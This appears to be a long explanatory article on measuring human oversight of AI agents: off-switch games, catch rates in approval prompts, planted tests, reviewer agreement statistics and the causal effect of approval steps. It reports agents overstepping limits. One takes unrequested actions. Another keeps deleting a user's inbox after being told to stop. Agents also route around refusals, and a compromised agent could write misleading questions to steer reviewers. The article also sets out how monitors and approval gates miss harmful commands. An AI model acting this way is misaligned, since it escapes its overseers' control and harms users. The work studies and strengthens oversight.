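The Off-Switch Game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework in which an AI learns a person's goals by interacting with them. The game assumes that asking takes no time or effort and that the human knows everything relevant. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* drops the first assumption. If each question takes the person's time, the best agent sometimes acts without asking, even when it isn't sure. The post gives the example of a household robot that would be safe but practically useless because it asks permission before it picks up a mug or rinses a plate.

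Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the second assumption and let each side see things that the other can't. In one of their examples, a user wants an AI to delete some files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether its code is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it yields zero:

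| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, without saying which code it has, the user should refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code. Asking about everything is worse because the user then has to refuse good and bad code alike on version 1.0. If the request showed which code the AI had, the user could decide correctly every time, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues also prove that if the human's observations add nothing to the AI's, meaning the reviewer has no residual information, there is a best policy in which the AI never asks.

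*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* models a robot and a human operator who each know something the other doesn't, with a penalty for asking questions. In its main example, a warehouse robot can reach for an item on a high shelf. The retrieval is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is about to collapse. The robot can see whether the shelf is sound, while the operator knows only that there is a 30% chance of a collapse. The robot doesn't know how much she would mind a collapse, and thinks there is a 50% chance that she would want to stop it. The penalty for asking is 100.

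If the operator ignores the fact that the robot chose to ask, she calculates that the retrieval is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 on average and approves it. The robot expects this, so it doesn't ask, and an unsafe shelf falls. But if both know that the robot asks only when the shelf is unsafe, she can infer the danger from a request. An operator who wants to avoid a collapse will then stop the robot, and this arrangement is worth 96 more on average than never asking.

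The model omits the obvious option of leaving the item alone when the robot knows the shelf is about to collapse. But it shows that the value of an approval request can depend on when the agent doesn't ask. If the robot asked before every retrieval, the operator would learn nothing from the requests, and with a 30% chance of collapse she would approve them all.

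## How often do people catch a harmful action placed in front of them?

A planted test directly measures how often reviewers catch harmful requests. The tester mixes harmless imitations of such requests with real ones and records whether the reviewer refuses them. In experiments of this kind from 2026, catch rates ranged from 14% to about two thirds.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

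Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, so none of their own projects were at stake. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved.

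The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%). Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that it allowed. These figures are enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
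| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either of them could stop a command, they would stop 943 in total, or 89.6%. Adding the person raises the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked, but only 5.2% (6 of 116) of those it missed. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, and a result as low as 6 would rarely happen by chance. Some commands apparently look innocent to both, so a second check is less useful than you would expect from the two separate catch rates.

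A project's owner could probably add more than the half-point, because the testers could contribute only what they noticed in the command and the surrounding session.

Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the automated reviewer refused harmless commands in this trial. The testers' d′ is therefore unknown. It would be zero if they refused harmless commands as often as harmful ones, about 0.8 if they refused 3% of harmless commands, and about 1.2 if they refused 1%.

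Testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's stayed flat. Anthropic does not say how it chose when to swap in the harmful command. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the decline may be due to differences between the testers who saw the command early and those who saw it late.

### Actions that nobody asked for

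An agent can also overstep by doing something that is harmless in itself but that the user never requested. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other 7 went beyond them. The participants worked under one of three arrangements:

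- 34 people answered a prompt for every action.
- 44 people had an automated reviewer, which allowed eight of the required actions and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven that overreached.
- 35 people first wrote four standing rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Each rule said "allow", "ask" or "never", and a prompt appeared only if the rule was "ask".

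People who answered every prompt stopped 60% of the overreaching actions, compared with 54% for those with the automated reviewer and 40% for those who wrote rules. The first group refused only about 6% of the required actions, which gives them a d′ of about 1.8.

The next table gives the share of prompts for each overreaching action that people approved.

| Overreaching action | Prompt for every action | Automated reviewer | Standing rules |
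|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

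Nearly everyone approved the assistant's call to the airport. Excluding that action would raise the catch rate from 60% to 68% among people who answered every prompt. But approving the call may not have been a mistake. A person who approves travel insurance may just want it, and with a real assistant, that approval would authorise the purchase. The experiment therefore measures how strictly people hold an agent to its original instructions rather than how well they recognise danger.

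The standing rules did worse mainly because most of them still left the decision to a prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreaching actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 produced prompts, and participants approved 133 of them.

The "never" rules may have raised the approval rates in the last column by filtering out the stricter participants, but this can't explain the group's low overall blocking rate, which also counts automatic blocks. After adjustment for the action and its place in the day, the rule-writers' blocking rate was an estimated 20 percentage points lower than that of people who answered every prompt (95% interval 8 to 32). The 14.5-point gap with the automated-reviewer group is less certain and was not statistically significant after correction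 for multiple comparisons. Late in recruitment, the study assigned new participants only to the rule-writing group, but the result was similar among those assigned at random.

Some of the "ask" rules were also hard to justify. Both actions that read private information were overreaching, so a "never" rule would have stopped them without interfering with the assigned tasks. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose a "never" rule, although they did not know what the assistant would later propose. In 56 cases, a participant wrote an "ask" rule for a kind of action they had earlier said the assistant should never take. When prompted, they approved the action in 24 of those cases.

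Rule-writers may have felt that writing the rules had already dealt with the risk, though the study did not test this. Participants reported similarly high control under all three arrangements, so asking users whether they feel in control would not have revealed the difference.

### Mistakes in finished code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied people who review what an agent has already produced. Each of the 36 participants knew at least basic Python and completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a visible failure, meaning that it failed the supplied checks and a comment exposed the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which violated a requirement but passed the checks.

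Participants had to make the checks pass before they could hand over the code, so they could not ignore a visible failure. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. To find a silent defect, participants had to read the code or think of a test that would expose it. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Someone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance was not zero.

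Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate was 75% for the billing task but 8% for a timetable task, in which the code wrongly merged classes that ran back to back. The rate also rose with self-rated skill, from 17% for beginners to 57% for advanced programmers.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they hadn't, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

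Most participants did check the code, but often in ways that could not have exposed the defect. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each of the 71 reviews got:

| Stage | Reviews that reached it |
|---|---|
| Did anything beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
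| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects through less targeted checks. The largest drop-off came between the first two stages, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its own work. Many of these reviews would have looked careful in a log that counted test runs.

A visible failure may have made people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so a larger study might not reproduce it.

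### Why the catch rates differ

A browser game provides much more data, though under less controlled conditions. In scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players made about 409,000 decisions to approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. The game warned them that some commands were threats. Its figures appear here beside those from the experiments, including those for the conventional prompt in the Cumulative Consent Ledger experiment.

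| Source | What people had to catch | How common it was | Catch rate | False-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Clearly dangerous command | One prompt per session | 14% | Not given |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Silent defect in code | 33% of tasks | 39% | Not given |
| Hossain and colleagues | Breach of the user's instructions | 50% | 45% | 8% |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (prompt for every action) | Unrequested action | 39% | 60% | 6% |
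| scalex.dev | Threat among coding commands | 34% | 66% | No overall figure |

Within a single study, people catch obviously harmful actions more often than less obvious ones. Players of the game missed 12% of plainly destructive commands, such as one that deletes the whole disk, but 35% of commands that accessed files outside the task, such as stored cloud passwords. The command they missed most often was "npm run analyze", which runs a script saved in the project. 65% of players approved it, even though the agent's log just above the prompt showed that the script sent data to an outside address.

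But obviousness can't explain why Anthropic's testers did worst, because the commands they were shown were clearly dangerous. The definition of harm can't explain it either, because a command that would damage almost anyone's project should be easier to refuse than an unrequested phone call.

Research on visual search suggests that rarity is a better explanation. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people also look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. Experience doesn't seem to protect them, since a meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals in how far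 rarity shifted their threshold for reporting a target.

If the rise from 7% to 30% comes entirely from a stricter threshold for saying that a target is present, the threshold moved by about 0.95 standard deviations. The same shift would lower the catch rate of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers from 45% to 14%, and their false-refusal rate from 8% to 1%, with no change in d′. The lower catch rate is close to Anthropic's 13.6%, so Anthropic's testers could have been just as good as the volunteers at telling dangerous commands from safe ones, but far readier to approve. The match may be a coincidence, since reading commands is unlike searching images.

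People also behave differently when they expect a trap. Players of the game were told to look for threats, while Anthropic's testers had no particular reason to expect any. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks. After seeing how their solutions had done, they fixed 51% in the next three. One participant reported checking more thoroughly because they suspected a trap, though practice could also explain part of the improvement.

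The effect of protecting one's own work is harder to judge, because nobody in these studies was doing so. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort. Users with real customer data might look harder and would know which folders matter, but they also have deadlines and see far fewer attacks. A catch rate from paid testers could therefore be too low or too high for a particular company, so the company has good reason to run its own test.

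People who catch every threat can also block many safe commands. In the game, 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% of players did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players blocked a routine command that clears old build files 45% of the time. A test that plants harmful actions but includes no harmless ones for comparison would give a perfect score to someone who refused everything.

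### What airports learned from planted threats

For years, airports have tested screeners with threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, bomb or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately displays a message that the threat was fictional. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images. Under EU rules, screeners whose catch rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

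The 88% figure may not apply to real weapons. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners elsewhere. One reason for caution is that some planted images look wrong. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them. After correcting for how they had chosen the sample, they estimated that 34% had visible artefacts or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. These flaws affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. Screeners who learn to spot them will score well without getting better at finding weapons.

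People reviewing an agent's actions may likewise learn to recognise the tests if every planted command contains an address like "evil-server.com" or has nothing to do with the surrounding task.

Planted tests can also change the performance they are meant to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for rare letters among similar ones. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra images that contained a target, students found more of the targets in the ordinary images, with no noticeable rise in false alarms. But when students were looking for both T and O and the extra images contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other.

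A company that plants only deletion commands may therefore make its reviewers better at catching deletions but no better at catching data leaks. Its measured catch rate would then be too high for leaks, and too high even for deletions on teams that don't get tests. Simpler methods may also improve detection as much as planted tests do. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a study of cancer screening, reports that inserting planted tests, or "catch trials", does not improve sensitivity over double screening.

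### Running a planted test on an agent

The planted command must never be able to run. Anthropic's method of changing only the text on the screen achieves this in a study, but in ordinary work a real action may be waiting behind the prompt. A company could use the following procedure:

1. The software holds a real request and shows the planted one first. The planted command exists only as text, with no connection to the tool that would run it.
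2. The software records the answer and discards the planted command, whatever the person chose.
3. It tells the person that this was a test, so that nobody starts investigating an attack that did not happen.
4. It then shows the real request and asks for a separate answer. An approval of the planted text must not count as permission for the real action.

The agent should not see the planted command or the person's answer to it, because either could change what it does next. The company should leave planted tests out of its normal approval rate. It can tell staff that tests will occur without saying when, though this may make them more careful than usual. Each person's first test is probably the best measure of their ordinary attention, since the explanation afterwards alerts them to the next one.

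Each harmful request needs a harmless control that looks similar. If the planted request uploads customer records to a public website, the control could upload a public manual to the same site. If it deletes the only copy of a database, the control could delete a temporary copy. Reviewers who refuse anything unusual will refuse both requests, so they will have a high false-refusal rate. The set should include obvious and subtle dangers, and the company should report a catch rate for each. Otherwise it could raise or lower its overall catch rate just by changing the mix.

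The number of tests depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For a margin of error E at 95% confidence, the usual approximation is

n = 1.96² × h × (1 − h) / E²

If the company expects a catch rate of 14% and wants to know it to within 5 percentage points, it needs

n = 3.84 × 0.14 × 0.86 / 0.0025 ≈ 185 tests

A margin of error of 2 points raises the number of tests needed to about 1,160. With only 20 tests, of which reviewers caught 3, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 36%.

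The company would want a similar number of harmless requests as controls. If reviewers refused 14% of 185 harmful requests and 3% of 185 harmless ones, the difference would be 11 points, give or take about 6, which would be enough to show that they were not refusing at random.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, which they are not if the same people take several. If each person takes m tests and the correlation between one person's results is ρ, the company should multiply n by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. With ten tests per person and a correlation of 0.1, it would need about 350 tests instead of 185.

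Testing too often also makes harmful requests seem common. Suppose that one real request in 1,000 is harmful and the company adds one planted test for every 200 real requests. Reviewers then see harmful-looking requests about six times as often as before. At that rate, 185 tests would be spread over 37,000 real requests, which would take a team that answers 2,000 a day nearly four weeks. Testing less often would disturb the team less but take longer.

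Finally, the company should give the same planted requests to its automated reviewer and fill in the four cells, as Anthropic's figures allow. The most important cell contains the requests that only the person caught. The planted requests should include some that depend on things people know and the software doesn't, such as a customer's spoken objection to sharing a file. A test containing only obviously dangerous commands will favour the software.

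### Asking reviewers to predict the action

A test that uses planted requests produces evidence only when one of them appears. *Stop Pressing 1*, a poster by Sabri at the DEF CON 34 hacker conference, proposes a measurement that can use every request. Before approving an action, the reviewer types a plain-language prediction of what it will do. The researcher then compares the prediction with what the action does, rather than with the agent's description of it.

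A reviewer might predict that "npm run analyze" will measure the size of the program's files. She would be wrong, because the script also sends data elsewhere, and her error would show that she had not understood the request. Wrong predictions about harmless requests also reveal misunderstandings, so a company could learn how attentive its reviewers are without waiting for rare dangerous requests.

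Sabri's design compares this prediction step with a plain confirmation button and with questions that the agent writes to check the reviewer's understanding. A compromised agent could ask about the innocent part of a command to draw attention away from the rest. The planted misbehaviour includes changed parameters, hidden side effects and misleading summaries. Sabri measures how often people catch it (h) and how often they flag clean requests (f). Sabri is piloting the method in high-school computer science classes and has not yet reported results.

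At $100 an hour, ten seconds spent typing a prediction costs about 28 cents, more than the 23 cents that an answer from a reviewer with a 13.6% catch rate could be worth in the earlier example. Writing a prediction also forces people to read the request, so they may perform better than they would without that step. A company could ask for predictions on a small random share of requests and plant tests only among the others, which reviewers can still answer with just a click.

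## Do reviewers agree with one another?

A planted test needs a request with an undisputed right answer, and many real requests don't have one. If an agent asks to install an unfamiliar package, one competent reviewer may allow it and another may refuse. An approval then partly reflects which reviewer the agent asked. The Utah police officers who waited for a more favourable judge took advantage of such differences.

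A company can measure this by sending the same requests to two people who can't see each other's answers.

### Subtracting chance

Raw agreement can be misleading because reviewers who approve nearly everything will often agree by chance. Suppose two reviewers each approve 97% of requests at random, without reading them. They both approve 0.97 × 0.97 = 94.09% of requests and both refuse 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09%, so they agree about 94% of the time.

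Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, give the formula:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement expected if each reviewer kept her own approval rate but ignored the content of the requests. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. For the two random reviewers, Po and Pe are both about 94%, so kappa is zero.

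Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more reviewers. Po becomes the share of reviewer pairs who gave the same answer, averaged over all requests. If two of three reviewers approve a request, for example, one of the three pairs agrees. Pe comes from pooling all the reviewers' answers. If 80% of them are approvals, two answers picked at random match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

### When refusals are rare

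Kappa can also make reviewers look unreliable when they agree on most cases. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe two vets who examined dogs' eyes to decide which dogs were fit for breeding. The vets agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes (88%), but kappa was only 0.18. Both vets passed nearly every dog, so chance alone would have produced 86% agreement. When the researchers altered the data so that about half the dogs passed, but kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

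The same thing happens with approvals. If two reviewers have the same h and f and make their mistakes independently, then

κ = p(1 − p)(h − f)² / (r(1 − r))

where r is their refusal rate. Two excellent reviewers who refuse 90% of harmful actions and 2% of acceptable ones have a kappa of 0.78 when half of the requests are harmful, but only 0.27 when 1% are. As *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* explains, kappa can't give credit for agreement that comes from expertise. If people approve most requests because most requests are fine, the formula counts much of their agreement as luck.

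One proposed remedy is to calculate 2 × Po − 1 instead. This gives the excellent reviewers 0.92 at a 1% base rate, but it also gives 0.88 to the two who approve 97% at random. A better addition is a separate figure for refusals, which Kowalska and colleagues also describe:

agreement on refusals = 2d / (2d + s)

Here d is the number of requests that both reviewers refuse, and s is the number that only one refuses. The result is 3% for the random reviewers and about 30% for the excellent ones. A company whose users approve nearly everything should report this figure next to kappa.

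### What people agree about

People largely agree on what an agent's tools do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, three people independently labelled 120 tools from only their names, descriptions and lists of inputs. Their agreement on the type of action, such as deleting or sending, was 0.88 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Fleiss' kappa was 0.89 for whether a tool handles sensitive data and whether it affects anything outside the user's own environment.

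Reviewers agree much less on whether an agent should go ahead. In the same paper's main experiment, 34 people answered a prompt for each of seven actions that nobody had requested. The published counts imply that two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer about 59% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.14.

Adding the day's 11 required actions, which nearly everyone approved, would raise kappa to at least 0.41. A company should therefore calculate kappa separately for each type of request, because mixing easy and contested requests can hide disagreement about the contested ones. There was a similar effect in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), where human reviewers had an overall kappa of 0.54 but scored between 0.12 and 0.27 on three of the qualities they rated, including relevance.

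In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer-science students read 156 scenarios and decided whether an agent should act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. All three gave the same answer in 79 scenarios. On the simpler question of whether the agent should act, pairs of students agreed 74–80% of the time, with kappas of 0.47, 0.56 and 0.60. The students were judging whether the agent could proceed without asking, so they might have agreed more often or less often about whether to approve a request.

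The students disagreed partly about how far an instruction extends. In one pair of scenarios, an agent moves a meeting. The user asked for the move in one version and only for a review of the calendar in the other. Across 12 such pairs, the share of votes for acting fell from 81% to 53% when the instruction no longer covered the action. The drop was 8 percentage points for one student and 58 for another.

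People also disagree more about some kinds of data than others. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 203 people what data they would let an AI assistant share with various tools. The participants were almost evenly split over account credentials but nearly unanimous about music listening history.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, June 2026) reports a kappa of 0.52 for reviewers played by a language model. The model labelled 125 coding-agent actions, many of them deliberately chosen to be difficult, as three personas: one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Kappas for pairs of personas ranged from 0.42 to 0.71. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. The result shows that the model's answers depend heavily on the attitude to risk it is told to adopt but, like the paper's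 simulation of reviewer fatigue, it does not measure human behaviour.

### One paper, two committees

In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submitted papers to two independent committees to measure how much its decisions depend on which reviewers a paper gets. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports on the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports on the second. The kappas below are calculated from the counts in these papers.

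| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

In 2021, the committees disagreed on 23% of papers, compared with the 35% we would expect from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Even when each committee was unanimous, the two sometimes reached opposite decisions, as they did on 24 papers.

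These rates don't apply to agents, because papers compete for limited places and many are borderline, while most agent commands are probably fine. But a company could copy the method by sending a random tenth of its requests to a second reviewer, which would add about 10% to the reviewing work, as it did at NeurIPS.

The company should record both reviewers' answers before they talk to each other. At ICLR, another machine-learning conference, reviewers can change their scores after they read the authors' replies and discuss the paper. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, found that the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 during this process in 2025. At NeurIPS in 2021, however, the correlation between the two committees' average scores barely changed, from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after. Apparently,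 discussion can make the reviewers in a group agree more while the outcome still depends almost as much on who is in the group.

### Why reviewers disagree

Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the leaders of the NeurIPS committees about the split decisions. They called the paper borderline in 48% of answers, stood by their own committee's decision in 45%, and thought the other committee was right in 7%. Sometimes one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

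Reviewers may disagree about an agent's actions because they are careless, tolerate different levels of risk or have been given an unclear standard. To tell these causes apart, a company can start by showing each reviewer some requests twice, a few weeks apart, with superficial details changed so that she doesn't recognise them. If she contradicts herself about as often as she contradicts her colleagues, the likely cause is inattention or borderline requests. If she and her colleagues are each consistent but give different answers, they are probably applying different standards.

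When the difference is only in risk tolerance, the stricter reviewer should refuse almost everything the lenient one refuses, and more besides. Cortes and Lawrence measured how much general strictness mattered at NeurIPS by splitting each score into three parts:

score = quality that reviewers agree on + the reviewer's general leniency + her particular opinion of this paper

The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. General leniency, the second part, explained less than a tenth of the variation, and correcting for it would have left most of the disagreement in place. No reviewer scored the same paper twice, so the third part combines lasting differences of opinion with careless mistakes.

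If the standard is unclear, written criteria should help. Several studies that gave people such criteria report high agreement:

- In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two people had a safety criterion for each case and agreed on 210 of 216 records of agents' work (97%).
- In *AURA-Eval* (2026), three people with a detailed rubric were unanimous about the safety of 70 of 84 actions (83%).
- *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.82 on which steps of a task were harmful, and credits its guidelines and training.

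But in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of people checking whether the agent had respected stated limits agreed on only 80% of 160 records. None of these studies compared the same cases with and without criteria, so the high agreement rates may partly reflect easier cases. A company could run that comparison by writing a rule for requests its reviewers disagree on, then giving similar new requests to some reviewers with the rule and others without it.

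Criteria can't settle every case. *AURA-Eval* dropped four samples after the reviewers' answers showed that the scenario contained no clear user request. In real use, the agent should ask the user what she wants when a request is unclear.

Reviewers may also disagree because one of them knows more than the others. For example, an engineer may remember that a server that looks idle runs payroll. A majority vote could discard the knowledge that makes her review useful, so the company should ask reviewers for their reasons before it treats a disagreement as an error.

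### Agreement is not accuracy

Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would be consistent but not correct if both accepted papers based on the number of references. Reviewers of an agent can also share a mistake, especially if they all rely on the same misleading prompt. In the browser game described earlier, 65% of players approved the command that secretly sent data to an outside address, so a majority vote would have let it through.

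Pushing reviewers to agree can make decisions worse. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated reviewers who changed their scores as real reviewers do after discussion, but without learning anything new about the papers. With the 2025 data, agreement rose, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real discussions can also correct mistakes, but the simulation did not include this effect.

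Disagreement sets a minimum error rate, as it did for the Utah judges. If two reviewers disagree on 23% of requests that have a right answer, their average error rate is at least 11.5%.

### Estimating what both reviewers missed

Two independent reviews can sometimes reveal how many harmful requests neither reviewer caught. Ecologists use the same idea to estimate the size of an animal population: they catch and mark some animals, then see how many of a second catch already have marks. If one reviewer catches n₁ harmful requests, the other catches n₂, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

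N = n₁ × n₂ / m

For example, if one reviewer caught 20, the other caught 15, and 10 were caught by both, the estimated total is 30. Together they caught 25, so they probably missed about five.

The formula assumes that a request one reviewer misses is no harder for the other to catch. This was false in Anthropic's trial, so the formula greatly underestimates how many commands both reviewers missed there. The testers caught 143 commands, the automated reviewer caught 937, and both caught 137. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of 978 commands, with 35 missed by both reviewers, but they actually missed 110.

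False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, one committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, with only three in common. The formula would give a total of about 169 papers with ethical problems, including 127 that both committees missed. Beygelzimer and colleagues do not make this estimate, and they report that reviewers were unsure which papers to flag, so many flags may not have been real problems. The estimate is also unstable because the overlap is so small. With five papers in common instead of three, it would be about 101.

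A company should therefore use the formula only on refusals that somebody has confirmed were correct, and only if the reviewers worked separately and are unlikely to miss the same dangers. The formula also needs many requests. If 1% are harmful and each reviewer independently catches half of those, both reviewers would catch the same two or three in 1,000 requests, and about 25 in 10,000. Planted tests take less work for dangers that the company already knows how to imitate, but double review can also uncover dangers that nobody thought to plant.

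## What would have happened without the approval?

A refusal prevents harm only if the harm would otherwise have happened. The causal effect of an approval step is therefore the difference between outcomes with the step and outcomes without it, for the same tasks:

effect = average outcome with the step − average outcome without it

Any one task runs either with the approval step or without it, so nobody can observe both outcomes. To measure the effect of approval, a company has to compare two groups of tasks that are otherwise alike, and the surest way to get them is to choose at random which tasks have the step. The company can compare the harm done, the number of tasks finished or the total cost.

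### Why the effect differs from the catch rate

Suppose that without approvals an agent would carry out 100 harmful actions in 10,000 tasks. With an approval step, reviewers refuse 40% of the harmful requests they see. A quarter of users switch the step off, so reviewers see only 75 harmful requests and refuse 30. In 10 of those cases, the agent reaches the same result another way. The step therefore prevents 20 harmful actions, half of the 40 it would prevent if reviewers saw every request and the agent never worked around a refusal.

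Asking for approval too often can reduce the amount of review, because some users respond by switching approvals off. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

The prospect of review can also change what the agent proposes. In the refund example, fewer customers tried to cheat because they knew a person checked claims, and an agent might likewise propose fewer harmful actions if it expected refusals. But a developer who counts on users to catch mistakes may release a less careful agent, and users who feel protected may give it riskier tasks. If the agent in the example proposed 125 harmful actions instead of 100, and users still approved 80% of them, it would carry out 100 harmful actions, as many as without the approval step.

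An approval step also has to be able to stop the agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop. Her instruction was only text in the agent's input, and no software enforced it.

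In that paper's own experiment, the catch rate equaled the causal effect, because every overreaching action would have run if there had been no prompts and the scripted assistant could not respond to a refusal. The approval step also led people who answered every prompt to refuse some required actions and spend an average of 142 seconds answering.

Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor as a gate that blocks actions without asking anyone, and let a real agent respond. They counted only harmful effects that occurred. The monitor detected 89% of violations, but for one agent the rate of harm fell by only 38 percentage points, from 43.3% to 5.0%. Even a perfect gate could not have lowered the rate by more than 43 points, because the harm often did not occur even without a gate.

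### Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harmful actions at or above that level that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher under manual approval at every severity level.

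Unlike the trial with paid testers, this comparison covers people's own projects. But users chose their own modes, and auto mode was not yet the default. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. If users already did this, the manual sessions would have included more work on live databases, and serious harm would have been more common in them even if both kinds of review were equally good.

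Some of the harm in manual sessions may also have come from commands that nobody reviewed, because many users have rules that let almost any command run without a prompt. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, so comparing it with manual sessions doesn't isolate the difference between a person's judgement and a model's.

Other differences could hide some of auto mode's advantage. Auto mode lets the agent work longer without stopping, so each session may contain more actions and more opportunities for harm.

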